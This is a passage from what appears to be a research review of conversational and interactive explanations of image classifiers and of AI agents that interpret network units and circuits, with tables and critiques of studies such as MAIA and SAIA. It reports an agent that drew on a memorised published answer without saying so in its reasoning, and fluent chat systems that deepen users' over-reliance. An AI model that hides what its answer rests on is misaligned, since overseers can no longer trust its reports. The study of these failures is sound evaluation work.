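A randomly chosen person from the interactive group has a better score than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 65 percent of the time, counting ties as half. This would be 50 percent if the format made no difference. The published p-value appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.007, which is still fairly strong evidence.

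This is a moderate effect, and extra information can't explain it, because the static group could see every answer. The result still calls for caution, because Mindlin and colleagues excluded almost half of the 200 people they recruited. Among those excluded were people who justified their final answers with "Work Life Balance", a random attribute that had no influence on the classifier. These people had misunderstood the classifier, so excluding them removed some of the weakest learners, possibly more from one group than from the other.

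The interactive group also did no better during the second phase, when the explanations were fresh. Choosing questions may therefore help people remember what they have learned rather than understand it in the first place. The final result may also have been partly due to chance.

Within the interactive group, people who asked more about individual attributes understood the classifier better (r = 0.51). The best performers typically began by asking which attributes mattered most and then asked what would happen if one of them changed. The worst performers more often started with what-if questions. This doesn't show that the order matters, since more motivated people may ask more and better questions.

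### Talking to an expert

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) let people ask anything they liked. The 60 participants came from 19 academic disciplines, and none did research on explainable AI. Participants looked at five photographs that three image classifiers had labelled identically, with either LIME or Grad-CAM explanations of each label. From these explanations, they had to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new images, so random guesses would be right a third of the time. They then discussed other examples by text with a human expert, whom they believed to be an AI system, and took the same test again.

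| | LIME, before | LIME, after | Grad-CAM, before | Grad-CAM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 38% | 53% | 82% | 92% |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 4.03 | 5.30 | 4.17 | 5.43 |
| Trust in the explanations (1 to 7) | 4.15 | 4.92 | 4.40 | 5.19 |

All of these gains were statistically significant, but on a test with five photographs, an increase of 10 or 15 percentage points is less than one extra correct choice. The type of explanation mattered much more than the conversation. Before the conversation, people shown Grad-CAM explanations were right more than twice as often as people shown LIME explanations, yet the two groups rated their own understanding almost the same.

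The study also had no group that took the test twice without a conversation in between, so some of the improvement that Zhang and colleagues measured could come from seeing the test a second time. This may also have happened in *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), a study of interactive simulations for teaching people about AI. Participants improved in every condition, including the controls with static material or little more than survey questions. The differences between conditions were not significant, although the group with the simulations showed stronger signs of applying what they had learned to other topics.

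Only 42 of the participants' 397 questions called for a new explanation, such as how the classifier would treat an image with both fish and people in it. Most questions were about basic concepts in machine learning, what the classifiers could do, or how LIME and Grad-CAM work. Several people thought a heat map showed the animals' temperature and asked how the system had measured it.

A short introduction could have corrected that mistake without any dialog, but only if its writer had anticipated it. Zhang and colleagues often couldn't predict people's questions, which is a good argument for letting people ask them. Once writers know the common misunderstandings, though, they can address many of them in a static explanation.

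The test also favoured the explanations, because Zhang and colleagues chose photographs for which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation. A participant who learned to pick the map that covered the most distinctive parts of the animal would do well. That rule could fail on other photographs, because an accurate classifier can have an odd-looking map.

### Controls for exploring an image

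Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, tested simple controls instead of conversation. They made mock-up explanations for a bird classifier in three styles: heat maps, lists of concepts, and example image regions. Each style came in a static version and three interactive ones:

- filtering, with a slider to hide or show parts of the explanation by importance;
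- overlays, which named a part of the bird, or marked where it was, when the user pointed at it;
- counterfactuals, with six menus for changing the bird's parts, such as turning a red wing blue, and seeing how the prediction and explanation changed.

Twenty-four people with varied knowledge of birds and machine learning tried all 12 combinations. They had about two minutes to explore each one before they had to name the parts of the bird that mattered most and least. The paper compares the versions by ratings and interviews rather than by accuracy on this task.

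Participants found it easiest to connect pixels with bird parts when they had overlays, and preferred overlays to the static version. Half of them mentioned that filtering made the explanations less overwhelming. But there was no significant difference in how well participants felt they understood the model.

Participants were most divided about counterfactuals. Twenty found them useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, and six used them to correct a misreading of the static concept lists. But 12 found them overwhelming, and 11 had trouble working out which edit had caused which change. Six menus with two options each gave 64 possible birds. In 61 of the 72 trials with counterfactuals, participants dealt with this by making one edit at a time and undoing it before the next.

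Panigrahi and colleagues recommend that the interface offer fewer options and prevent people from making several edits at once. They also warn that users might keep editing until the explanation agrees with what they already believed. Their interactive and static versions were not directly comparable. For example, filtering replaced the heat map's colours with a plain mask. The study is therefore more useful for designing a dialog than for deciding whether dialogs teach more than static explanations.

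### Choosing the explanation for the user

Some systems adapt to the user without needing the user to think of the next question. *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes one that estimates what the user already understands and chooses which contrast to explain. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "woman". A user who knows the classifier recognises people well, but doubts it can tell women from men, needs to hear why it didn't choose "man". A user who isn't sure it can recognise people would learn more from a contrast with "deer".

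The explanations are called fault-lines. A fault-line is a minimal set of concepts to add or remove so that the classifier changes its output. To turn a goat into a sheep, for instance, the fault-line adds wool and removes the beard and horns. The system finds candidate concepts by clustering image regions that strongly influence the classifier, and uses TCAV to pick those that matter for the two classes. It then looks for the changes $\delta$ that minimize

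$$
\alpha D(\delta_{\text{pred}},\delta_{\text{alt}})+\beta\lVert\delta_{\text{pred}}\rVert_1+\lambda\lVert\delta_{\text{alt}}\rVert_1
$$

Here $\delta_{\text{pred}}$ removes concepts of the predicted class and $\delta_{\text{alt}}$ adds concepts of the alternative class. The term $D$ penalizes changes that fail to switch the output, and the other two terms keep the number of concepts small. The system changes the activations of the last convolutional layer rather than the photograph, so it doesn't need to generate a realistic image.

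Akula and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose the contrast, using trial and error in dialogs with 15 people. They rewarded it when the user then correctly answered a question about the classifier, and rewarded it more when the dialog was short. They call this a theory of mind, but say they aren't trying to reconstruct a user's true mental state. In practice, the network learns which contrasts tend to help people.

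In the main experiment, each group of participants studied 25 images with the outputs of VGG-16 and a different type of explanation. They then predicted its outputs for eight new images without any explanation. Each group had 12 people with no background in computer vision and 5 with one. The score is called "justified trust", but it measures understanding, since it is based on how well people can predict the classifier.

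| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the classifier's outputs | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| LIME | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| TCAV | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| Fault-lines without the user model | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Fault-lines chosen by the user model | 72.1% | 74.5% |

The last two rows test adaptation, and they differ by only 3 or 4 points. Fault-lines without the user model already did far better than LIME or TCAV, so most of the advantage came from the type of explanation. Akula and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other networks, where the user model added between 1.0 and 4.1 points. Scores were higher with the user model in all six comparisons, which suggests a real but small benefit. However, the groups for those two networks had only four non-experts and two experts each. The researchers also removed poor concepts and fault-lines by hand, so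 a fully automatic version would probably do worse.

An earlier experiment in the same paper is closer to a real dialog. One of three groups, from a total of 120 participants, asked questions about a blurred photograph of a person, and the system answered by revealing relevant parts of it. This group later predicted the system's behaviour significantly better than people who had seen only its answers, or its answers with saliency maps. But the dialog also revealed more about how the system combined evidence from different body parts, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from asking questions and how much from better information.

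### Chat systems and over-reliance

TalkToModel, by Slack and colleagues, lets people type questions about a classifier of tabular data. According to *InterroLang* (2023), which adapts it to text classifiers, TalkToModel translates each question into a simple query language, runs the query, and puts the result into a template. This is meant to prevent made-up explanations. Mindlin and colleagues note that users preferred TalkToModel's chat to a dashboard, but argue that the evaluation did not rigorously measure whether users understood the classifier better.

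*InterroLang* does include a prediction test. Participants read a text, saw one explanation at a time, and decided after each whether to guess the classifier's label or ask for another explanation. They used about four turns on average and guessed correctly in 84 to 95 percent of cases, depending on which types of explanation they had seen. The paper concludes that people predict a model more reliably after a dialog than after a single explanation. That conclusion is hard to accept, because no separate group saw only one explanation, and four of the six participants had co-written the paper. The result shows that people wanted more than one explanation, but not how much the extra ones helped. In a few cases, the explanations led participants to the wrong answer.

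*SimXAI* (2026) replaces the conversational part of TalkToModel with a new one. Across 30 completed sessions, users of the new version answered more questions about the explanations correctly and rated the system higher, especially for clarity and remembering context. Since both versions were dialogs, the comparison doesn't show whether either is better than a static explanation.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard of explanations. The conversation could improve people's understanding of the AI system, and it increased their trust in it. But people in both groups over-relied on the system, following its advice even when it was wrong. Over-reliance got worse when language-model agents powered the conversation.

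He et al. suggest that this is due to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand a mechanism better than they do. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) similarly warns that a language model's fluency could strengthen this illusion while actual understanding gets worse.

### Understanding, satisfaction and speed

People's ratings are a poor measure of what they have learned, and can be too low or too high. In the income experiment, the interactive group predicted the classifier better but didn't feel they understood it better, and were no more confident in their answers. In the experiment by He and colleagues, trust rose even though people already trusted the system too much. Zhang and colleagues also measured an increase in trust, but didn't test whether it was justified.

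What-if questions are the clearest example of a useful method that people dislike. In the income experiment, the best performers asked these questions much more often than the worst, but both groups rated them the least useful. Many of Panigrahi and colleagues' participants found counterfactuals overwhelming. In *InterroLang*, counterfactuals had the lowest helpfulness ratings of any explanation, partly because the system often failed to produce one that changed the label. Designers who kept only the highly rated questions might remove some of the most informative ones.

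There is little evidence on speed. Akula and colleagues found no significant difference between groups in the time people took to answer the test questions. Mindlin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which interactive explanations improved understanding but took longer and left people less satisfied. A dialog that takes twice as long may still be worthwhile, but a fair test would compare it with a static explanation studied for the same amount of time.

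### What else could explain the gains?

The four main studies differ in how well they rule out other explanations.

| Study | More evidence in the dialog? | More time? | Human help? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindlin and colleagues | no | not reported by group | no | separate static group |
| Zhang and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | same people, before and after |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | yes, in some versions | about the same | no | same people, all versions |
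| Akula and colleagues, with and without the user model | no | not reported | no | separate group without it |

The most serious problem with the study by Zhang and colleagues is that participants had help from a human expert. Conversations averaged 27 turns, and the expert could notice and correct misunderstandings. An hour with a good tutor would probably improve most people's understanding of most subjects. The result is therefore better evidence of what an ideal dialog system might achieve than of what people would learn by clicking through a fixed set of tools.

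The main gap in the income experiment is how long each group took. Participants took a median of 26 minutes, but that combines both groups. If the interactive group spent longer on the explanations, the extra study time alone could account for their better scores. A static report is also easy to skim, while people who have to click for each answer may read it more carefully. If so, a report that revealed one answer at a time might work just as well as a dialog.

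### What carries over to hidden units

The experiments on image classifiers cover a few units, the class outputs, but these already have names. A person studying a hidden unit has to come up with the concept first. The income classifier was even easier in this respect, because every attribute had a name and the interface listed the available questions.

Choosing questions might help more with a hidden unit, since the user can follow up an idea that nobody else had thought of. But it might help less if the user chooses images that fit their own guess. Most of Wason's students chose their tests this way and announced a wrong rule. Such a user could learn less from twelve images they chose than from twelve that someone else picked to rule out common mistakes.

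Some practical lessons probably carry over. Starting with an overview, such as the top-activating images, before asking what-if questions seems sensible, although the evidence for this order is only a correlation. The interface should allow only one edit at a time, because people have trouble separating the effects of several. Above all, the test of understanding should be whether the user can predict new activations. Over-reliance is a risk here too, since a fluent system could persuade a user to accept a wrong description of a unit.

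### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would give people the same evidence about the same hidden units, and vary only who chooses it. For each unit, the researchers would prepare about 60 items in advance, including top-activating images, moderate activations, near misses, saliency maps and edited images with their activations. Each participant would see 12 items for each unit, under one of three conditions:

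- **Own choice.** The participant picks each item after seeing the last one.
- **Someone else's choice.** The participant sees the 12 items that an earlier participant picked for this unit, in the same order.
- **Fixed set.** The participant sees 12 items that an expert chose in advance to separate the most likely concepts.

Everyone would see each item for the same length of time and write down their current guess before seeing the next, which would keep time and effort roughly equal. Nobody would get help from a human. Each person would work under all three conditions in random order, with a different set of units in each, so differences in ability would largely cancel out.

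Afterwards, participants would predict the unit's activation on 40 new images, and their score would be the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The new images should cover the unit's full range of activations and include near misses and edited images. Using only the most extreme photographs would make the test too easy, because people can often tell these apart after seeing a fixed set of examples. Another group would see no evidence, which would show how well people can do by guessing. Participants would also rate their understanding and confidence, so the researchers could compare these ratings with the scores.

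The number of participants depends on how large an effect would matter. Suppose that a difference of 0.05 in the average correlation is worth detecting, and that the difference between two conditions varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.15. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent level, the experiment needs about

$$
n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times 0.15}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 71
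$$

people. The 0.15 is an assumption that a pilot study would have to check, and comparing several pairs of conditions would require more people. The experiment also needs many units, perhaps 50 or more from several layers, because some are much easier to interpret than others. The researchers should fix the rules for excluding participants in advance, and shouldn't exclude anyone for misunderstanding a unit.

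If people did better with items they chose themselves than with the same items chosen by someone else, choosing would itself help, perhaps because each item answers a question the person already has. If people did equally well in these two conditions, and better than with the fixed set, the benefit would come from the items people choose, and a static explanation could include them. If people did best with the fixed set, a well-designed static explanation would serve most users better, and dialogs would mainly be useful for units that it fails to explain.

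## Can an AI agent conduct the dialog?

An interpretability agent is an AI system that chooses and runs experiments on another model and revises its hypotheses from the results. Such agents can carry out every step of a dialog about a unit. It is less clear whether their experiments are worth the extra effort compared with one-shot labeling, a simpler method in which a model describes the unit from a fixed set of evidence in a single pass. Agents have beaten one-shot systems in several studies of image networks, but they did no better in one study of language models that gave both systems the same underlying model and tools.

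### How MAIA works

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, describe MAIA, an agent built on the vision-language model GPT-4V. The user gives it a task, such as describing one unit of an image network, and MAIA works in a loop:

1. It usually begins by retrieving the 15 images from ImageNet's validation set that activate the unit most. Each comes with its activation and a mask that darkens everything except the most active region.
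2. It forms hypotheses and writes a short Python program to test them. The program can generate images from text or edit them, for instance by adding antelope horns to a horse.
3. An interpreter runs the program and returns the new images with their activations and masks.
4. MAIA revises its hypotheses and writes another program, or it stops and gives a description and a short label.

MAIA can also prompt a new instance of GPT-4V, without the earlier experiments in its context, to describe the highlighted regions. This serves the same purpose as showing the images to a person who hasn't heard the guess.

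Two details of the design probably make MAIA's experiments weaker than a careful person's. The editing tool generates an image from a text prompt and then edits that image, so MAIA can't remove something from the photographs that activate the unit most. MAIA also chooses which results to log and can't use unlogged results in later experiments, so an odd result that fits none of its hypotheses could easily get lost.

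MAIA's forerunner worked only with text. In 2023, several of the same researchers published FIND, a benchmark of artificial functions whose behaviour they knew in advance. A language-model agent probes these functions and describes them, and an automatic test compares its descriptions with the functions' actual behaviour, according to the project page for *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024). MAIA added images and a larger set of tools.

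### An experiment with dogs and backgrounds

One of MAIA's published experiments has an outcome that anyone can check without judging a description. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to distinguish four dog breeds using images in which each breed usually appeared against its own type of background, such as snow or a beach. The test images changed these pairings, so a classifier that relied on backgrounds would make mistakes.

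The researchers first picked the 50 most informative units in the last layer. They gave MAIA definitions of a "selective" unit and a "spurious" one but didn't tell it which backgrounds went with which breeds. For each unit, MAIA looked at the top-activating images and often generated images of all four breeds in several environments. If the top images all had the same background, it tested whether the background was responsible. Suppose a unit's top images all show corgis in snow. MAIA can then test a corgi on a beach and a bulldog in snow. The unit is selective for corgis if only the first image activates it, and detects snow if only the second does.

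MAIA labeled 22 of the 50 units as selective. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on those units alone, using the same unbalanced images as before.

| Units used | How they were chosen | Accuracy on the test images |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | all units | 73.1% |
| 50 | standard statistical selection | 77.9% |
| 22 | at random | 70.5% |
| 22 | standard statistical selection | 75.7% |
| 22 | by MAIA | 83.7% |
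| 22 | statistical selection with balanced images | 86.5% |

MAIA did almost as well as a method that had access to balanced images, in which breed and background were unrelated. This is good evidence that its experiments separated the two kinds of unit. But the conditions were favourable, because its prompt already included an instruction to look for spurious units and the whole dataset had been generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4. MAIA made its test images with version 1.5, so they probably resembled the training images much more closely than generated images usually resemble photographs.

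### MAIA compared with experts and MILAN

For the main evaluation, MAIA described 100 units in each of three networks: ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, a transformer trained without labels; and the image encoder of CLIP, which learned to match images with text. Eight interpretability researchers described a quarter of the units with the same tools. They used a median of 7 interactions per unit, and up to 39 for difficult ones. The one-shot baseline was MILAN, a captioning model that describes a unit from the images that activate it most.

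To score the descriptions, GPT-4 wrote prompts for images that should activate the unit and for neutral images that shouldn't. For each description, a second copy of GPT-4 picked the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. The researchers generated the images and measured the unit's activation. A good description should produce a large gap in activation between the two groups.

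| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.56 | 2.17 | 2.69 |
| DINO | 1.35 | 2.15 | 3.30 |
| CLIP | 1.06 | 1.66 | 1.42 |

These gaps use averages weighted by the number of units in each layer, because the published averages for DINO don't match the results by layer. MAIA beat MILAN on all three networks. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe MAIA as often on par with the experts, which seems a little generous for ResNet-152 and DINO. But the experts described only 25 units per network, so the comparison is rough.

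MAIA's advantage came mostly from late layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, MAIA's gap was 5.36 and MILAN's was 3.37. In the first block after the initial layer, both had a gap of 0.09. Experts had trouble with early layers too. In CLIP's first block, the images that fitted their descriptions activated the units less than the neutral images did. Early units often respond to edges and textures, which are hard to isolate by prompting an image generator.

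The test also relies entirely on generated images, so a description that is too narrow could still score well.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic units with known concepts. Each unit runs an object detector for its concept, and its activation is the detector's confidence. Some units respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the correct concept with two descriptions and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA to MILAN 73 percent of the time, MAIA to the experts 53 percent of the time, and the experts to MILAN 83 percent of the time.

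The synthetic units have known correct answers, but their concepts all have short names that an object detector recognises. Tests on them therefore can't show how MAIA handles a unit like the one for vertical rails, whose concept was missing from the vocabulary.

### Did the experiments help?

MILAN is a weaker model than GPT-4V, so MAIA might have won even without running experiments. This possibility was tested on the quarter of units that the experts had described. One version of MAIA could see only the top-activating images. Other versions generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 or the newer DALL-E 3. The table lists the same gap as before.

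| Network | Top images only | With Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.99 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
| DINO | 1.85 | 2.21 | 2.15 |
| CLIP | 0.44 | 1.87 | 2.44 |

With Stable Diffusion as the generator, generating images made a large difference for CLIP but only a small one for ResNet-152 and DINO. Much of MAIA's lead over MILAN on those two networks may therefore come from a better describing model. The better generator helped on two of the three networks, so poor images were probably limiting the agent. MAIA also did worse on average when it had generated images but not the top-activating photographs, which supports starting a dialog with those photographs.

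### Why MAIA still needed supervision

Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples. In one case, it generated an underwater image that activated a unit more strongly than any of the top photographs. It then gave a description specific to that image without testing alternatives.

MAIA's instructions may have encouraged this. Its log can include a reminder to keep experimenting while activations are below a threshold, so one very high activation looks like success. A better rule would require the agent, before it stops, to test images that should *not* activate the unit.

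Tool errors also misled MAIA, because the generator and the editing model sometimes didn't follow all of its instructions. Requests to remove something failed more often than requests to replace it, so the researchers told MAIA to ask for replacements, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie. They also warn that a problem may exist even if MAIA doesn't find one.

### An agent that tests its own conclusion

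*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) adds a final check to a MAIA-style loop. Its agent, SAIA, looks for attributes that a model relies on to recognise an object, so it studies outputs instead of hidden units. Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for two groups of images of the object, one with the suspected attribute and one without. If the model's scores for the two groups aren't far enough apart, SAIA examines the exceptions and starts another round of experiments. It can run up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

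For example, SAIA concluded that one model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. In the check, images of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so SAIA looked into that instead.

The researchers tested SAIA on 130 artificial models with 18 types of known dependency. One model detects birds but scores them lower unless they are on a beach. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' scores better with each round and overtook those of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and underlying model. SAIA also beat the best of ten independent runs of that agent, so repeated attempts alone can't explain the gain. However, the final score comes from almost the same test that SAIA uses to decide when to stop, which gives it some advantage over a single run of the MAIA-style agent.

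Ten additional models depended on two attributes each. Five needed both attributes, such as a bench being wooden and on a beach, and five needed at least one. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that needed both and in one of the five that needed at least one, while the MAIA-style agent never found both.

The self-check explains the difference well. Suppose SAIA has concluded "wooden benches". If the model requires both wood and a beach, many images of wooden benches will get low scores, and SAIA will notice the mistake. If either is enough, every wooden bench will get a high score. Metal benches will get low scores unless they happen to be on a beach, so the incomplete conclusion passes. The check is therefore good at finding descriptions that are too broad but poor at finding ones that are too narrow. A polysemantic unit would cause the same problem. The agent could reduce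 it by going back to images known to activate the unit and looking for any that its description doesn't cover.

SAIA also did worse on dependencies that are rare in real photographs, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when the wearer is a man. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's expectations limit which hypotheses it considers.

### Verification without an agent

A system can test its hypotheses without choosing its own experiments. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* describes a fixed procedure that crops a unit's top 20 images to the most active regions, groups the crops by appearance, and picks two concepts for each group from a list. The procedure then tests the concepts on generated images and keeps those that pass, but it never revises a hypothesis.

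On ResNet-50, images generated from the concepts activated the units 46 percent of the time without any of these steps. Selecting units with distinctive top images and grouping the crops raised this to 73 percent, and verification raised it to 86 percent, so choosing better evidence helped more than testing the concepts. The last increase is partly automatic, because the procedure discards concepts with below-average activation rates and then recalculates the average for the rest. The average would rise even if all the concepts were equally good and their rates differed only by chance. Testing the remaining concepts on newly generated images would have corrected for this.

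The procedure still had an advantage on a classifier of satellite images, where generated images look very different from real ones. Its activation rate was 75 percent, compared with 43 percent for CLIP-Dissect. But a fixed procedure can't find the right concept if it isn't on its list, whereas an agent could at least propose a new one.

### Agents for features of language models

SAGE (2025) runs an agent in a loop to explain sparse-autoencoder features in language models. The agent proposes several explanations of a feature, writes texts to test them, and revises the explanations according to the feature's activations.

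InterpAgent, the system by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, does much the same and can also search for features that match a request such as "Spanish". Revising a description after testing can improve it. For one feature, the one-shot description mentioned expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting but missed informal French, which all four revised descriptions included.

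The overall results are less convincing. For each feature, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked the one-shot description against up to four revised ones on seven measures. A revised description came first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's language model, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if all five descriptions were equally good, a revised one would come first 80 percent of the time by chance. Gemini's result is close to chance, and GPT-4o mini's is below it. Claude's one-shot descriptions came first for 10 of 60 features, compared with the 12 expected by chance.

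The win rates alone are no evidence that revision improved the descriptions, though this doesn't prove that the revisions were useless. Comparing the first and final descriptions directly on new texts would be a much better test.

Researchers have also started to use such agents as components of larger systems. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to label visual concepts for classifiers that base their decisions on a set of concepts. The agent's instructions are to run small experiments, with one to three prompts or edits at a time, and to stop when it is confident. After 25 rounds, the system instructs it to conclude. This version can edit existing images, so it could use the top photographs themselves to test whether a concept is necessary. Labels matter more in such a classifier than in a catalogue of units, because people may read them as the reasons for a decision.

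### When the agent did no better

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* compares an agent with a one-shot system at explaining circuits in language models. A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task, such as completing a sentence about two people with the correct name. The components were mostly attention heads, which aren't units in the sense used here, but the dialog is similar. The agent had to work out what each component does, and a second language model judged whether its answer matched the explanation that human researchers had published.

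Both systems used Claude Opus 4.1. The one-shot system received the results of a standard set of experiments on ten sentences, including interventions that replaced a component's output with its output for another sentence. The agent started with less evidence but could design its own experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. On six tasks, it did about as well as the one-shot system, and neither consistently matched the human explanations.

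Agreement with published explanations is an imperfect measure, partly because the published explanation can be incomplete. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous word, but when the team checked 150 texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. An agent that reported this would lose points even though its explanation was more accurate.

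The language model may also remember the published answer. When the team asked Claude about the best-known circuit without giving it any data, it listed the components and their roles. During the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task, so a reader of its reasoning would not have noticed. For less famous circuits, it could sometimes guess a plausible answer from the task alone.

To find out how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed until more than 70 percent of the mixture was noise, then fell sharply for both systems. The fall shows that memory can't fully explain their accuracy. The earlier stability is harder to interpret, since the systems could have been relying on memory or finding the remaining pattern in the noisy data.

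The team also tried a measure that needs no human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers used this to score how well each system had grouped the heads on five of the tasks, on a scale from −1 to 1. The agent's average was higher than the one-shot system's on two tasks and lower on three. The difference was clearly larger than the variation between runs on only one task, where the agent did worse. Human groupings scored higher than both systems' averages on four tasks and matched the higher one on the fifth. So the agent's lack of advantage isn't just a result of comparing its answers with published ones.

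### Circuits that no model could have memorized

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reduced the problem of memorization by using 84 small artificial circuits in which the roles of all 163 components are known. It left out the famous circuit that Claude had memorized. The agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by changing the component's activation. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again.

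With four different language models, the agent chose the correct category out of five for 67 to 79 percent of components. Always choosing the most common category would be correct for 44 percent. The agent's written descriptions were weaker, with average scores between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1.

The stronger models failed mostly during testing. Their first hypotheses usually fitted the observations, but their tests were incomplete, their code failed, or they never resolved the question. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, yet only 52 percent of its code ran without error, compared with 93 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent's description should therefore come with a record of which tests ran.

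### Why iteration helps in some cases

Iteration can help only if the initial evidence leaves questions unanswered. MILAN used only top-activating images, which often fit several concepts, so MAIA's experiments could add a lot of information. The one-shot system for circuits already had the results of interventions. If a standard set of tests answers the main question, an agent that designs its own tests may just repeat them.

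The new tests also have to be able to expose the likely mistake. SAIA's self-check could expose it when a bench had to be both wooden and on a beach, but not when it had to be only one of the two. Repeating the check would not have helped, because the incomplete description would have passed each time.

Unreliable tools can also cancel the benefit. A bad edit or a program that tests the wrong component gives the agent a reason to abandon a correct hypothesis. The one-shot system avoids this risk because it makes no further changes.

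Finally, the scoring method has to give more precise answers higher scores. In the circuit study, the judge chose the closest match from a short list of published roles, so a roughly correct one-shot answer could get the same score as an agent's more exact one. The weight-swapping test is less vulnerable to this problem, but it only measures how the systems grouped the components.

One-shot labeling is a sensible first step, and an agent can then study the units where the label fails on new images or where several labels fit equally well. A fair test of the agent would give the one-shot system the same model, the same total computation and a good standard set of experiments. The results above may underestimate current agents, since GPT-4V and Claude Opus 4.1 are no longer among the strongest models.

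### Asking a model about activations directly

LatentQA (2024) and Activation Oracles (2025) replace the series of experiments with a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer free-text questions about them. A user could ask what language the text is in, or what the model being studied is about to output.

These systems usually read many activations at once for one particular input, which differs from finding what a single unit responds to across all inputs. Their answers can also sound convincing without being based on the activations, since a language model can guess a lot from the wording of a question.

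There are several ways to check an answer:

- Ask about something known, such as a secret word that the researchers trained the model to keep.
- Keep the question the same but substitute activations from an unrelated text. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the question.
- Give a second model only the original text. If its answers are just as good, access to the activations has added little.
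- Change the activations and watch the model's output. If the answer was "the model is about to reply in French", removing the relevant direction should make a French reply less likely.

If the interpreter's answer describes a unit, the user should test that description as a hypothesis on new inputs. The interpreter is then a quick way to get candidate concepts.

### What a person gains and loses

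The main advantage of an agent is scale, because it can work on many units at once. An expert who needs seven interactions for a typical unit can't study thousands of them. An agent can also run controls that people tend to skip, such as sham edits and images that shouldn't activate the unit under any candidate concept, if its instructions require them. Its code and results form a record that another person can check.

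When an agent conducts the dialog, the person loses the practice of forming guesses and seeing them fail. That may matter, since choosing questions worked better than reading a full report in the income experiment. An agent's final label leaves out most of the evidence, so someone who reads only the label has even less information than the readers of that report. The agent also decides which concepts to test, so it may never test one it has no word for.

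A person can keep some of these benefits by looking at the top images and writing down a guess before reading the agent's description. They can then predict the unit's activations on a few of the agent's test images and compare the predictions with the results. This takes a few minutes per unit, so it is practical only for important units or a sample of units.

For a large set of labels, the person can check a random sample on images that the agent never saw. Suppose an agent labels 1,000 units and a person checks 50. If 10 labels fail, about 20 percent of all labels are probably wrong, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. The sample has to include labels that the agent was confident about, since it was confident about the underwater image too.
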